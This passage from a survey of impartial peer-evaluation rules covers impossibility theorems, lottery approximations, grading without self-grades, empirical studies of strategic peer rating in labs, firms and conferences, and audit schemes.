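The rule works less well when the leaders disagree. Suppose Ben instead puts Cleo first and Ana second, which could select the set 1, 3, 6. Fourth would then be the only place in Cleo's set but not in Ben's, so Ana would drop to fourth, although Cleo places her first and Ben places her second.

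Holzman and Moulin also admit that the rule isn't monotonic and gives the leaders more power than the rest. Drawing the leaders at random would remove the imbalance of power but wouldn't make the rule monotonic. In 2011 they asked whether an impartial and monotonic rule could produce every possible ranking. Cembrano and colleagues still listed this as an open question in 2023.

### The conflict with unanimity

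A stronger requirement is that the result respect every comparison on which all agents agree. If everyone places Ben above Cleo, Ben must finish above Cleo, even if the agents disagree about everyone else. Cembrano and colleagues call this *unanimity* and prove that no impartial rule satisfies it for any group of two or more agents.

Their proof for four agents starts with everyone submitting the ranking Ben, Cleo, Dan, Ana. The agents then move Ana from last place to first, one agent at a time, and leave the rest of their ranking unchanged, so everyone always ranks Ben above Cleo and Cleo above Dan.

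| Who has switched | What the result must be | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No one | Ben, Cleo, Dan, Ana | Everyone submits this ranking |
| Dan | Ben, Cleo, Dan, Ana | Dan's switch leaves him third, below Ben and Cleo |
| Dan and Cleo | Ben first, Cleo second | Cleo's switch leaves her second, below Ben |
| Dan, Cleo and Ben | Ben first | Ben's switch leaves him first |
| Everyone | Ana not first | Ana wasn't first before her own switch |

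In the last row, everyone submits the ranking Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan, so Ana must come first, which is a contradiction. A lottery doesn't avoid this, because each row concerns places that are certain.

The proof resembles some proofs of Arrow's theorem, the best-known impossibility result about voting. Kenneth Arrow showed that with three or more alternatives, a rule that turns voters' rankings into a single ranking can't have all three of the following properties:

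- It respects every comparison on which all voters agree.
- It is not a dictatorship, in which one voter's ranking is always the result.
- It orders any two alternatives using only the voters' comparisons of those two.

An impartial rule can't be a dictatorship, because a dictator could change her own place. Arrow's theorem therefore rules out an impartial rule with the first and third properties. Cembrano and colleagues show that the conflict remains even without the third property. Most voting systems escape Arrow's theorem by giving up that property, but this doesn't work for impartial rules.

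However, separating voters from candidates doesn't solve every incentive problem. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Eberl and Lederer (2026) study rules that combine voters' rankings of alternatives. They prove that strategyproofness conflicts with a ranking version of the principle that an alternative should win if it beats every other by majority.

### Who stands above whom

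An agent may care about more than her own position in a ranking. Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other*, give the example of an online job market in which applicants rank one another. An applicant in third place is more likely to get the job if the two above her are weak, so she may want to influence who ranks above her.

*Impartial social rankings* (Alcalde-Unzu, Berga and Gjorgjiev, 2022) uses the stricter definition of impartiality from the first section, which prevents this. Under that definition, an agent's report can reorder the people above her and reorder the people below her, but it can't move anyone past her.

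Suppose a firm ranks all its senior staff above all its junior staff, lets the juniors order the seniors, and lets the seniors order the juniors. Each person's report reorders only the other group, so the rule meets the strict definition, but no junior can ever rank above a senior.

Cembrano and colleagues report that under the strict definition, no rule can give every agent access to every place. Some positive results remain if one agent has a fixed place, and a strict rule can be monotonic and still use information about everyone. Whether the strict definition is worth this loss depends on how the ranking is used. The weaker definition is enough if salaries depend only on rank, but it isn't enough for the job applicants.

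### Approximate rankings by lottery

Kahng and colleagues use lotteries to imitate familiar ranking rules. They define a rule as impartial if an agent's report does not affect her probability of taking any given place.

Some impartial rules are designed to imitate the Borda count, in which each ballot gives $n-1$ points to the person in first place, $n-2$ to the next, and so on down to zero. No impartial rule can always stay close to it. Suppose five people submit ballots that list the group in the same circular order, each starting from a different person. Everyone then has 10 points. Ben's ballot is Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan, Eva. If he moves himself above Ana, he has 11 points and comes first. If he moves himself below Cleo, he has 9 and comes last. An impartial rule must give him the same position in both cases, so in at least one of them it puts him two or more places away from his Borda rank.

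An impartial lottery must give Ben the same chances in both cases, so in at least one of them it has at least a 50 percent chance of placing him two or more places from his Borda position. In a group of 100, the same argument gives an error of 50 places.

Kahng and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker goal. Their target rules use only the percentage of people who rank each agent above each other agent. An agent's place is acceptable if the target rule would have put her there after a small change in these percentages, which may be different for each agent.

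Their first method divides the agents into $k$ random groups, and each group uses the target rule to rank everybody. An agent usually gets the place that a group other than her own gave her. Each agent is guaranteed at least a $1 - 4/k$ chance of getting a place that the target rule could produce if the percentages changed by less than $400/k$ points. The proof sets $k$ to the cube root of $n/\ln n$, rounded down. With 1,000 agents, $k$ is only five, so the guaranteed chance is 20 percent and the allowed change is up to 80 points, which makes the guarantee practically worthless. Even with a million agents, the allowed change is still nearly 10 points.

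The second method draws a random committee and reserves places for its members. Suppose twelve people draw a committee of Ana, Ben and Cleo.

| Committee member | Reserved places |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 7, 10 |
| Ben | 2, 5, 8, 11 |
| Cleo | 3, 6, 9, 12 |

If Ben's and Cleo's reports put Ana sixth, she takes seventh, her nearest reserved place. Each member has different reserved places, so no two can get the same one, even though different people decide where each member goes. The committee then orders the other nine people in the remaining places. With a small committee, these shifts from the reported place are small, but the ranking relies on few opinions.

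A simpler method splits the group into two random halves. Each half ranks the other, and the organiser merges the two lists by taking names from each in turn. For some target rules, the merged ranking can be far from the one the rule would produce, so the method has no general guarantee of accuracy.

All three methods nevertheless did well in simulations with eight to 40 agents, especially in the larger groups. Kahng and colleagues scored each final ranking by how often it agreed with the ballots about a pair of agents, and compared that score with the best possible. In one setting with moderate disagreement, a random ranking would score about 65 percent of the best possible, while the impartial methods came much closer to 100 percent. The first method's results varied most, because it occasionally puts an agent in an essentially random place. The simulated agents reported honestly, so the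 results measure only how much accuracy the impartial methods lose.

### Grades and the cost of leaving out self-grades

Some groups need grades instead of a ranking. Olckers and Walsh cite a study of peer grading in which students felt uneasy about ranking one another, because a ranking doesn't show how large the differences are.

Grades are much easier to make impartial than rankings. The organiser can give each agent the average of the grades she gets from the others. This is enough if agents care only about their own grades. Grades, unlike places in a ranking or shares of a fixed sum, don't limit one another, so any number of agents can get 80 points.

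The drawback is that a generous grader can finish below someone whom everyone rates lower, as in the earlier example from Ng and Sun. Case 1 below has the same pattern, and case 2 shows why a different formula wouldn't help.

| | Ana grades herself | Ana grades Ben | Ben grades Ana | Ben grades himself | Both rate higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 85 | 75 | 65 | 55 | Ana |
| Case 2 | 60 | 75 | 65 | 80 | Ben |

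Without the self-grades, Ana gets 65 and Ben gets 75 in both cases, which is the wrong order in case 1. No other formula can solve the problem for two people, because the two cases look identical without the self-grades but have different correct orders.

In larger groups, other people's grades help. Suppose everyone agrees on the quality of each person's work, but some graders add more points than others. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the quality of Ana's and Ben's work, and $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ the points that each adds when grading. If each of $n$ people gets the average of the others' grades, Ana's lead over Ben is

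$$q_A - q_B - \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{n-1}.$$

In the first case, Ana's work is 10 points better than Ben's, but she adds 20 points more than he does, so she finishes 10 points behind him. In a group of eleven, the same generosity would reduce her lead by only 2 points.

With three or more people, the organiser can remove this kind of bias by subtracting each grader's average from her grades. But this doesn't correct for some graders spreading their grades more widely than others. Suppose Ana gives Ben 90 and Cleo 10, Ben gives Ana 60 and Cleo 50, and Cleo gives Ana 60 and Ben 50. After the subtraction, Ana has two grades of +5, for a total of 10, while Ben has +40 and −5, for a total of 35. Ben finishes ahead even if he and Ana both agree with Cleo that Ana is better than Ben.

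Ng and Sun prove that no adjustment can fully solve the problem, because no ranking method without self-grades can be monotonic, treat all agents alike and respect an order everyone agrees on (unanimity). Olckers and Walsh explain that Ohseto (2012) strengthened this result by showing that monotonicity and unanimity conflict even if the method may favour some agents, as long as there are enough different grades.

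Counting the self-grades would resolve the two cases in the table only if agents graded themselves honestly. It would also make the rule no longer impartial, because each agent could raise her own grade.

### When grades become ranks

Once the organiser turns the grades into ranks or prizes, leaving out self-grades no longer makes the rule impartial, for the same reason that banning self-nomination doesn't make plurality rule impartial. Suppose eleven colleagues grade one another, and each gets the average of ten grades. Ana has 82 and Ben has 84, including a 90 from Ana. If she gives him 60 instead, his average falls to 81 and she overtakes him. The same problem arises if a teacher grades on a curve, or if a firm gives a bonus to the five people with the highest grades.

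A fixed pass mark avoids this. If everyone with an average of at least 80 gets a certificate, Ana's grades can affect whether Ben gets one but not whether she does. The organiser must set the mark before seeing the grades, though, and can't decide in advance how many people will pass.

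## How people manipulate peer evaluation, and what impartial rules cost in use

In the last example, Ana overtook Ben by giving him a 60 instead of a 90. If people seldom do this, a group has little reason to accept the drawbacks of an impartial rule. Researchers have looked for this behaviour in the laboratory, where they can compare reports with a neutral judgement, and in a few settings where people had more to lose.

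### Envelopes and art

In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) had 160 students prepare letters for half an hour in groups of eight. The students printed form letters, addressed the envelopes by hand and put them in a box. Each then counted the envelopes in the others' boxes and rated their quality from 0 to 1. A supervisor did the same. Later a letter carrier from the US Postal Service, who had no stake in the result, counted and rated all the envelopes.

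Pay depended on the number of envelopes multiplied by their quality. Under a piece rate, students earned a dollar for each quality-adjusted envelope. The tournaments added a 25-dollar bonus for the best student in the group. One tournament counted only the supervisor's assessment, while another also counted the peers' assessments.

| Average per student | Piece rate | Tournament, supervisor judges | Tournament, peers judge too |
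|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes finished | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Quality-adjusted, according to the letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Quality-adjusted, according to peers | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

When peers could affect the bonus, they gave one another credit for about a fifth less than the letter carrier did. Fewer than half of their counts were right, compared with almost 80 percent under the piece rate. Still, most students reported far more than zero, even though reporting zero for everyone would have best served their own interests. Only nine of about 280 assessments were zero.

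The piece-rate sessions also provide a small test of impartiality. In half of them, students' pay depended on their peers' assessments, but no student's assessments affected her own pay. Carpenter and colleagues found no significant difference between these sessions and those in which only the supervisor's assessment counted. If anything, the students were slightly generous to one another.

In the first tournament, peer assessments had no effect on anyone's pay, yet students marked one another down by almost one envelope, though the difference is only weakly significant ($p = 0.09$). Carpenter and colleagues attribute this to an emotional response to competition, which by their estimate explains 47 percent of the marking down in the other tournament. An impartial rule would remove the strategic part of the marking down, but perhaps not the emotional part.

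Manipulation also reduced output. In the tournament with peer assessment, only 60 percent of students expected the others to report their output correctly, and students finished about 2.5 fewer envelopes than in the other tournament. In the published version, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) also conclude that tournaments increase effort only without office politics. The theory in the earlier sections takes people's merits as given, so it leaves out the possibility that impartial rules increase effort.

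In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) had participants create works of art and review one another's. Olckers and Walsh report that participants gave direct competitors lower scores than other peers when the winners had to split a prize, but treated both about equally when every winner got the same prize and the number of winners was unlimited. The second version resembles the fixed pass mark at the end of the previous section. But competition also made the work more innovative and more diverse, so a group may not want to give it up just to get fairer reviews.

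People who manipulate peer evaluations seem to target their most direct competitors. In an experiment by Leibbrandt and colleagues (2018), which Olckers and Walsh describe, two men and two women competed for two higher payments and reported on one another's output. When a quota reserved at least one of the payments for a woman, women under-reported other women's work more often.

### Promotions in a Chinese firm

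In *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment*, Huang, Shum and colleagues (2019) studied 7,778 ratings by 153 employees of a professional service firm between 2010 and 2014. Everyone rated everyone in their department, including themselves, on a scale from 0 to 10. To qualify for promotion, employees had to meet objective requirements, such as tenure and project experience, and be rated in the top half of those at their level in the department.

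These requirements provide a benchmark because meeting them should raise an employee's ratings by about the same amount whoever the rater is. The table shows the estimated differences, in points, from the rating a colleague of another rank gives an employee who hasn't met the requirements.

| Rater | Employee hasn't met the requirements | Employee has met them |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague of another rank | 0 | +0.17 |
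| Colleague of the same rank | +0.44 | +0.11 |

Colleagues of other ranks rated employees higher if they met the requirements, while colleagues of the same rank, who competed with them for promotion, rated them about a third of a point lower if they did. Huang and colleagues interpret this as strategic. In the table, however, rivals rated qualified employees almost the same as others did. Most of the distortion came from rivals' generous ratings of unqualified employees, who weren't yet a threat. Pure selfishness doesn't explain this generosity well, because an unqualified colleague with a high rating can still push the rater out of the top half. Huang and colleagues suggest that raters may be generous to mask their bias against stronger rivals.

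The firm could have made its ratings impartial by ignoring self-ratings and ratings from colleagues of the same rank, as long as people of different ranks don't compete for the same promotions. This is the partition method with ranks as the groups. It would have lost little information here, since the average rating from other ranks had a correlation of 0.98 with the overall average. When Huang and colleagues simulated promotions without same-rank ratings, the chance of promotion stayed the same for 47 percent of employees, and the changes had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Manipulation therefore had a real but modest effect on most careers. In a firm where nearly everyone has the same rank, few ratings would remain.

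### Friends and honest mistakes

An impartial rule does nothing to prevent favouritism, which was the main problem in a study of small businesses in Amravati, India. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) asked business owners to rank one another. J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs* gives the sample as 1,345 households in nine neighbourhoods. The researchers then gave $100 grants to a random third of the owners so they could check the rankings against results.

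The owners knew a great deal about one another. A grant earned 9.4 percent a month on average, but 24 to 30 percent for those their peers ranked in the top third. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error.

The researchers told half of the respondents that their rankings would influence who got a grant. VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* reports that these respondents lied to favor friends and family. Olckers and Walsh call the loss of accuracy substantial.

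Hussam and colleagues found that simple measures, including small payments for accuracy and having people report in front of others, could restore truthful reporting. Unlike the rules for friends and enemies described earlier, these measures don't require the organiser to know who is close to whom.

Impartial rules also don't prevent honest mistakes. Olckers and Walsh cite a survey in Abidjan by Dupas and colleagues (2022), in which people ranked their neighbours from poorest to richest. Many rankings were circular (for example, A poorer than B, B poorer than C, and C poorer than A), and they correlated only weakly with other measures of wealth. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Trachtman and colleagues (2021) found that residents agreed on who was needy but were describing long-term circumstances and couldn't tell who needed help immediately.

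Impartial rules can make mistakes more harmful. A rule that discards some reports leaves fewer to average, so each error carries more weight. If the rule also limits who may judge whom, the judges may be people who know less.

### What splitting reviewers costs

This problem arises at scientific conferences, where many reviewers have papers of their own under consideration. To make the review impartial, the organisers can split the authors into two groups that review only each other's papers, and decide separately which papers to accept from each group. But the best reviewer for a paper may be in the same group as its authors, and so unable to review it.

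Suppose only Ana is an expert on Ben's topic, only Ben on Cleo's and only Cleo on Ana's. If each paper needs one reviewer, all three can have an expert. But any split into two groups puts two of the three together, so one paper loses its expert. Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, extend this example to $k$ reviews per paper. They put $2k+1$ people in a circle and make each an expert on the next $k$ people's papers. The circle then has $k(2k+1)$ expert reviews. A split into groups of $k$ and $k+1$ leaves at most $k(k+1)$ of them possible, so the guaranteed fraction can't exceed

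$$\frac{k+1}{2k+1}.$$

With three reviews per paper, that is 57 percent. A random split keeps at least half on average.

Real conferences do much better than the worst case. Dhull and colleagues used data from a machine-learning conference, the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They measured expertise by the similarity between a paper and a reviewer's earlier publications, and first matched each paper to a single author. A random split lost less than 20 percent of the best unrestricted assignment's total similarity.

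With one review per paper, a better method lost less than 1 percent. It starts from the best unrestricted assignment and links each reviewer to the author she reviews, which forms closed circles of people. It then puts neighbours in a circle into different groups. This always works unless a circle has an odd number of people, in which case one pair of neighbours has to share a group. The method chooses the pair that loses the least expertise.

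With more groups, the loss disappears. If each paper gets three reviews, each author must be in a different group from at most six others, the three she reviews and the three who review her. Seven groups are therefore enough to keep the best assignment. But the conference must then decide on each group's papers separately, and one group may happen to have more strong papers than another. In the ICLR data, Dhull and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in scores between groups, but the largest gap between two groups' score distributions was 11 percentage points with seven groups, compared with 5 or less with two.

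### When authors can't be separated

Most papers have several authors, who all need to be in the same group. If Ana has written a paper with Ben, and Ben has written one with Cleo, all three must be grouped together. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, found that such chains linked the 1,417 authors at ICLR 2017 into 253 separate clusters, the largest with 371 authors and 133 of the 489 papers.

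A conference can break up large clusters by not asking the most prolific authors to review. Excluding 50 authors (3.5 percent) reduced the largest cluster to 18 papers, but the excluded authors may be among the most experienced reviewers. The problem may also get worse as a field grows. In 2018, the largest cluster had 274 of the 911 papers.

Splitting the 2018 authors into two groups along these lines reduced the average similarity by about 11 percent, hardly more than a random split that ignored joint papers. In effect, each paper had half as many potential reviewers. The more elaborate method of Dhull and colleagues reduced it by 11.7 percent on the same data, or by 8.9 percent after they excluded 53 prolific authors from reviewing.

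Similarity is only a rough measure of expertise, so neither loss means that reviews would be 11 percent worse. Both studies also treated the authors as the only reviewers. A real conference can use outsiders who have no paper under review, and they can review papers from either group.

The organisers must also merge the two groups' rankings, although no reviewer has compared papers across groups. Xu and colleagues interleave the rankings, so papers from two equal groups alternate. If quality is unrelated to group membership and each group's ranking is correct, every paper probably ends up near its correct place. But for 911 papers in two equal groups, their formula guarantees, with 95 percent probability, only that no paper is more than about 277 places off.

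Xu and colleagues also show that no ranking, impartial or not, can always respect every comparison reviewers make. If one reviewer puts paper A above B, another puts B above C, and a third puts C above A, any ranking must contradict at least one of them. They therefore use a weaker requirement. Suppose the papers fall into two sets, and every reviewer who read papers from both prefers those from the first. The ranking should then put a paper from the first set above one from the second whenever some reviewer read both. Their method meets this requirement. They conjecture that no impartial procedure can meet it if shared reviewers connect all the papers, so keeping the groups apart may be unavoidable.

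### Rewarding agreement

Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, proposed a different way to discourage manipulation. Merrifield had 113 telescope applications to assess for the European Southern Observatory, which would take a working week at 20 minutes each. Their plan spreads this work among the applicants.

1. Each applicant receives $m$ proposals from others in her subfield.
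2. She ranks them in the order she thinks the community would choose, not by her own preferences. If she misses the deadline, the observatory rejects her proposal.
3. The observatory combines all the rankings with the Borda count.
4. The observatory moves an applicant's own proposal up a few places if her ranking agrees well with the combined one, and down if it agrees badly.

One possible measure of agreement is

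$$Q = 1 - \frac{1}{\lfloor m^2/2 \rfloor} \sum_j |a_j - c_j|,$$

where $a_j$ is the place she gives proposal $j$ and $c_j$ is its place among the same $m$ proposals in the combined list. Perfect agreement gives $Q = 1$, and an exactly reversed ranking gives zero.

The plan isn't impartial, because an applicant's report affects both her rivals' points and her own reward. It relies on the reward for matching the consensus to outweigh the gain from ranking a rival too low. Suppose Ana ranks eight proposals, agrees with the consensus on all of them, and would move up if her $Q$ were above 0.6, a threshold that Merrifield and Saari suggest. If she moves the best proposal from first place to last, her $Q$ falls to 0.56 and she loses the reward. At best she overtakes one rival, so she does worse overall if the reward is more than one place. But if she moves that proposal only to fourth place, her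 $Q$ is 0.81, so she keeps the reward and her rival still loses three points.

Merrifield and Saari tested the plan in a simulation with 100 applicants, of whom 10 percent ranked at random and 5 percent deliberately reversed their rankings. The measure distinguished both groups from the competent reviewers fairly easily. A more careful manipulator, like Ana in the second case, would be much harder to spot.

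Like other rewards for agreement, this one also encourages conformity. If Ana thinks a speculative project is brilliant but expects others to dislike it, she does best by ranking it low.

### Applicants as reviewers

Observatories took up the idea of having applicants review one another. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) describes a trial with Canadian-led proposals that the regular committee also graded. The two sets of results were somewhat correlated and seemed to match on the weakest proposals. The applicants with the highest committee grades didn't take part, so the trial couldn't show whether peers recognise the best proposals.

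Gemini then used applicant review for a programme limited to 10 percent of its telescope time, according to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020). That paper also mentions that the US National Institute of Food and Agriculture ran a pilot in 2016 but had not published the results. Dhull and colleagues report that the US National Science Foundation briefly tried a method meant to prevent strategic reviewing, but that the method has no theoretical guarantees.

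ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, has used distributed peer review on a much larger scale. In *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process*, Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues (2022) report that more than 1,000 reviewers assessed 1,497 proposals. ALMA was the first observatory to award most of its observing time this way. Applicants rated 73 percent of the comments as helpful, and rated those from students and senior researchers about equally. These ratings don't measure whether reviewers ranked the proposals honestly.

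If an observatory has applicants rank each other's proposals and merges all the rankings into one list, the review is not impartial, because applicants can improve their own position by ranking rivals low. In a large pool, each applicant gains little by doing this, since someone who reviews ten of 1,500 proposals can push down at most ten competitors. The combined harm may still be large, as Dhull and colleagues cite research showing that even a small fraction of strategic reviewers can significantly lower the average quality of accepted papers.

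### Audits and detection

An organiser can also keep an ordinary rule and try to catch people who misuse it. Olckers and Walsh describe such a scheme, by Rai (2002), for giving aid to the poor. Suppose Ana says she is poor and her neighbour Ben says she is rich. If neighbours know each other's circumstances, one of them is lying, so the aid agency needs to investigate only when reports conflict. The threat of an audit may be enough to keep everyone honest.

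Under this scheme, an honest mistake can look like a lie, as in friend-based ranking. Ana and Ben can also agree to call each other poor, which leaves no conflict to investigate. Rai addresses this collusion by limiting the budget. If both claim to be poor, each gets half the money, whereas a poor person whose neighbour admits to being rich gets all of it. This makes lying less attractive, but it penalises poor people who have poor neighbours.

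Audits work best when the organiser can find out the truth with some effort. In a scheme by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), an instructor grades a few of the assignments that students also grade. The students don't know which ones, so they have to grade all of them carefully. This catches favours to friends as well as attacks on rivals, which an impartial rule can't do. Audits are of little use for a prize that depends on taste, because the organiser has no correct answer to compare with.

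Statistical tests can detect manipulation without knowing the correct answer. Stelmakh and colleagues (2021) test whether people's rankings improve their own positions by more than chance would explain. The organiser can still use any rule and assign the best reviewers, but the test can only catch manipulation after it happens. It is also designed to detect self-interest, so it would miss a reviewer who helps a friend. Jecmen and colleagues (2024), cited by Olckers and Walsh, report that groups who trade good reviews are hard to find too.

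Manipulating a ranking well also takes practice. When Stelmakh and colleagues encouraged participants to manipulate their rankings, many reversed them. Reversal can backfire for someone near the bottom, because it moves her closest competitors towards the top. The best strategy was to put the closest competitors last and the most distant ones first. With some nudging, most participants learned it after a few rounds against honest opponents, so an organiser who repeats the same contest every year can't rely on participants to keep manipulating badly.

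### Few tests in the field

There is little evidence on how impartial rules work in practice. Olckers and Walsh count 37 papers on impartial mechanisms, almost all of them theoretical. They also list 16 empirical studies of peer evaluation: six field studies, seven laboratory experiments and three observational studies. None of the six field studies appears to compare an impartial rule with the rule it would replace. In one of the laboratory experiments, on impartial hiring, Kotturi and colleagues (2020) had 320 online workers assess job applications.

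The reward-division experiment described earlier had small stakes, and research on Spliddit has mostly looked at its other tools. A small part of a user study by Lee and Baykal (2017) covered the impartial credit tool, but according to Olckers and Walsh the study gave no insights into preventing manipulation. The ICLR studies measure how reviewer assignments would change but don't measure how reviewers would behave.

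A field test would also need to compare the impartial rule with peer evaluation that people manipulate. Olckers and Walsh point out that even manipulated peer evaluation can be better than an outside committee, which may cost more and know less. An impartial rule would have to gain more from preventing manipulation than it loses by discarding reports and using less expert judges. A firm like the one in China could test this cheaply by leaving out same-rank ratings in half of its departments and comparing how well promoted employees later do in each half.
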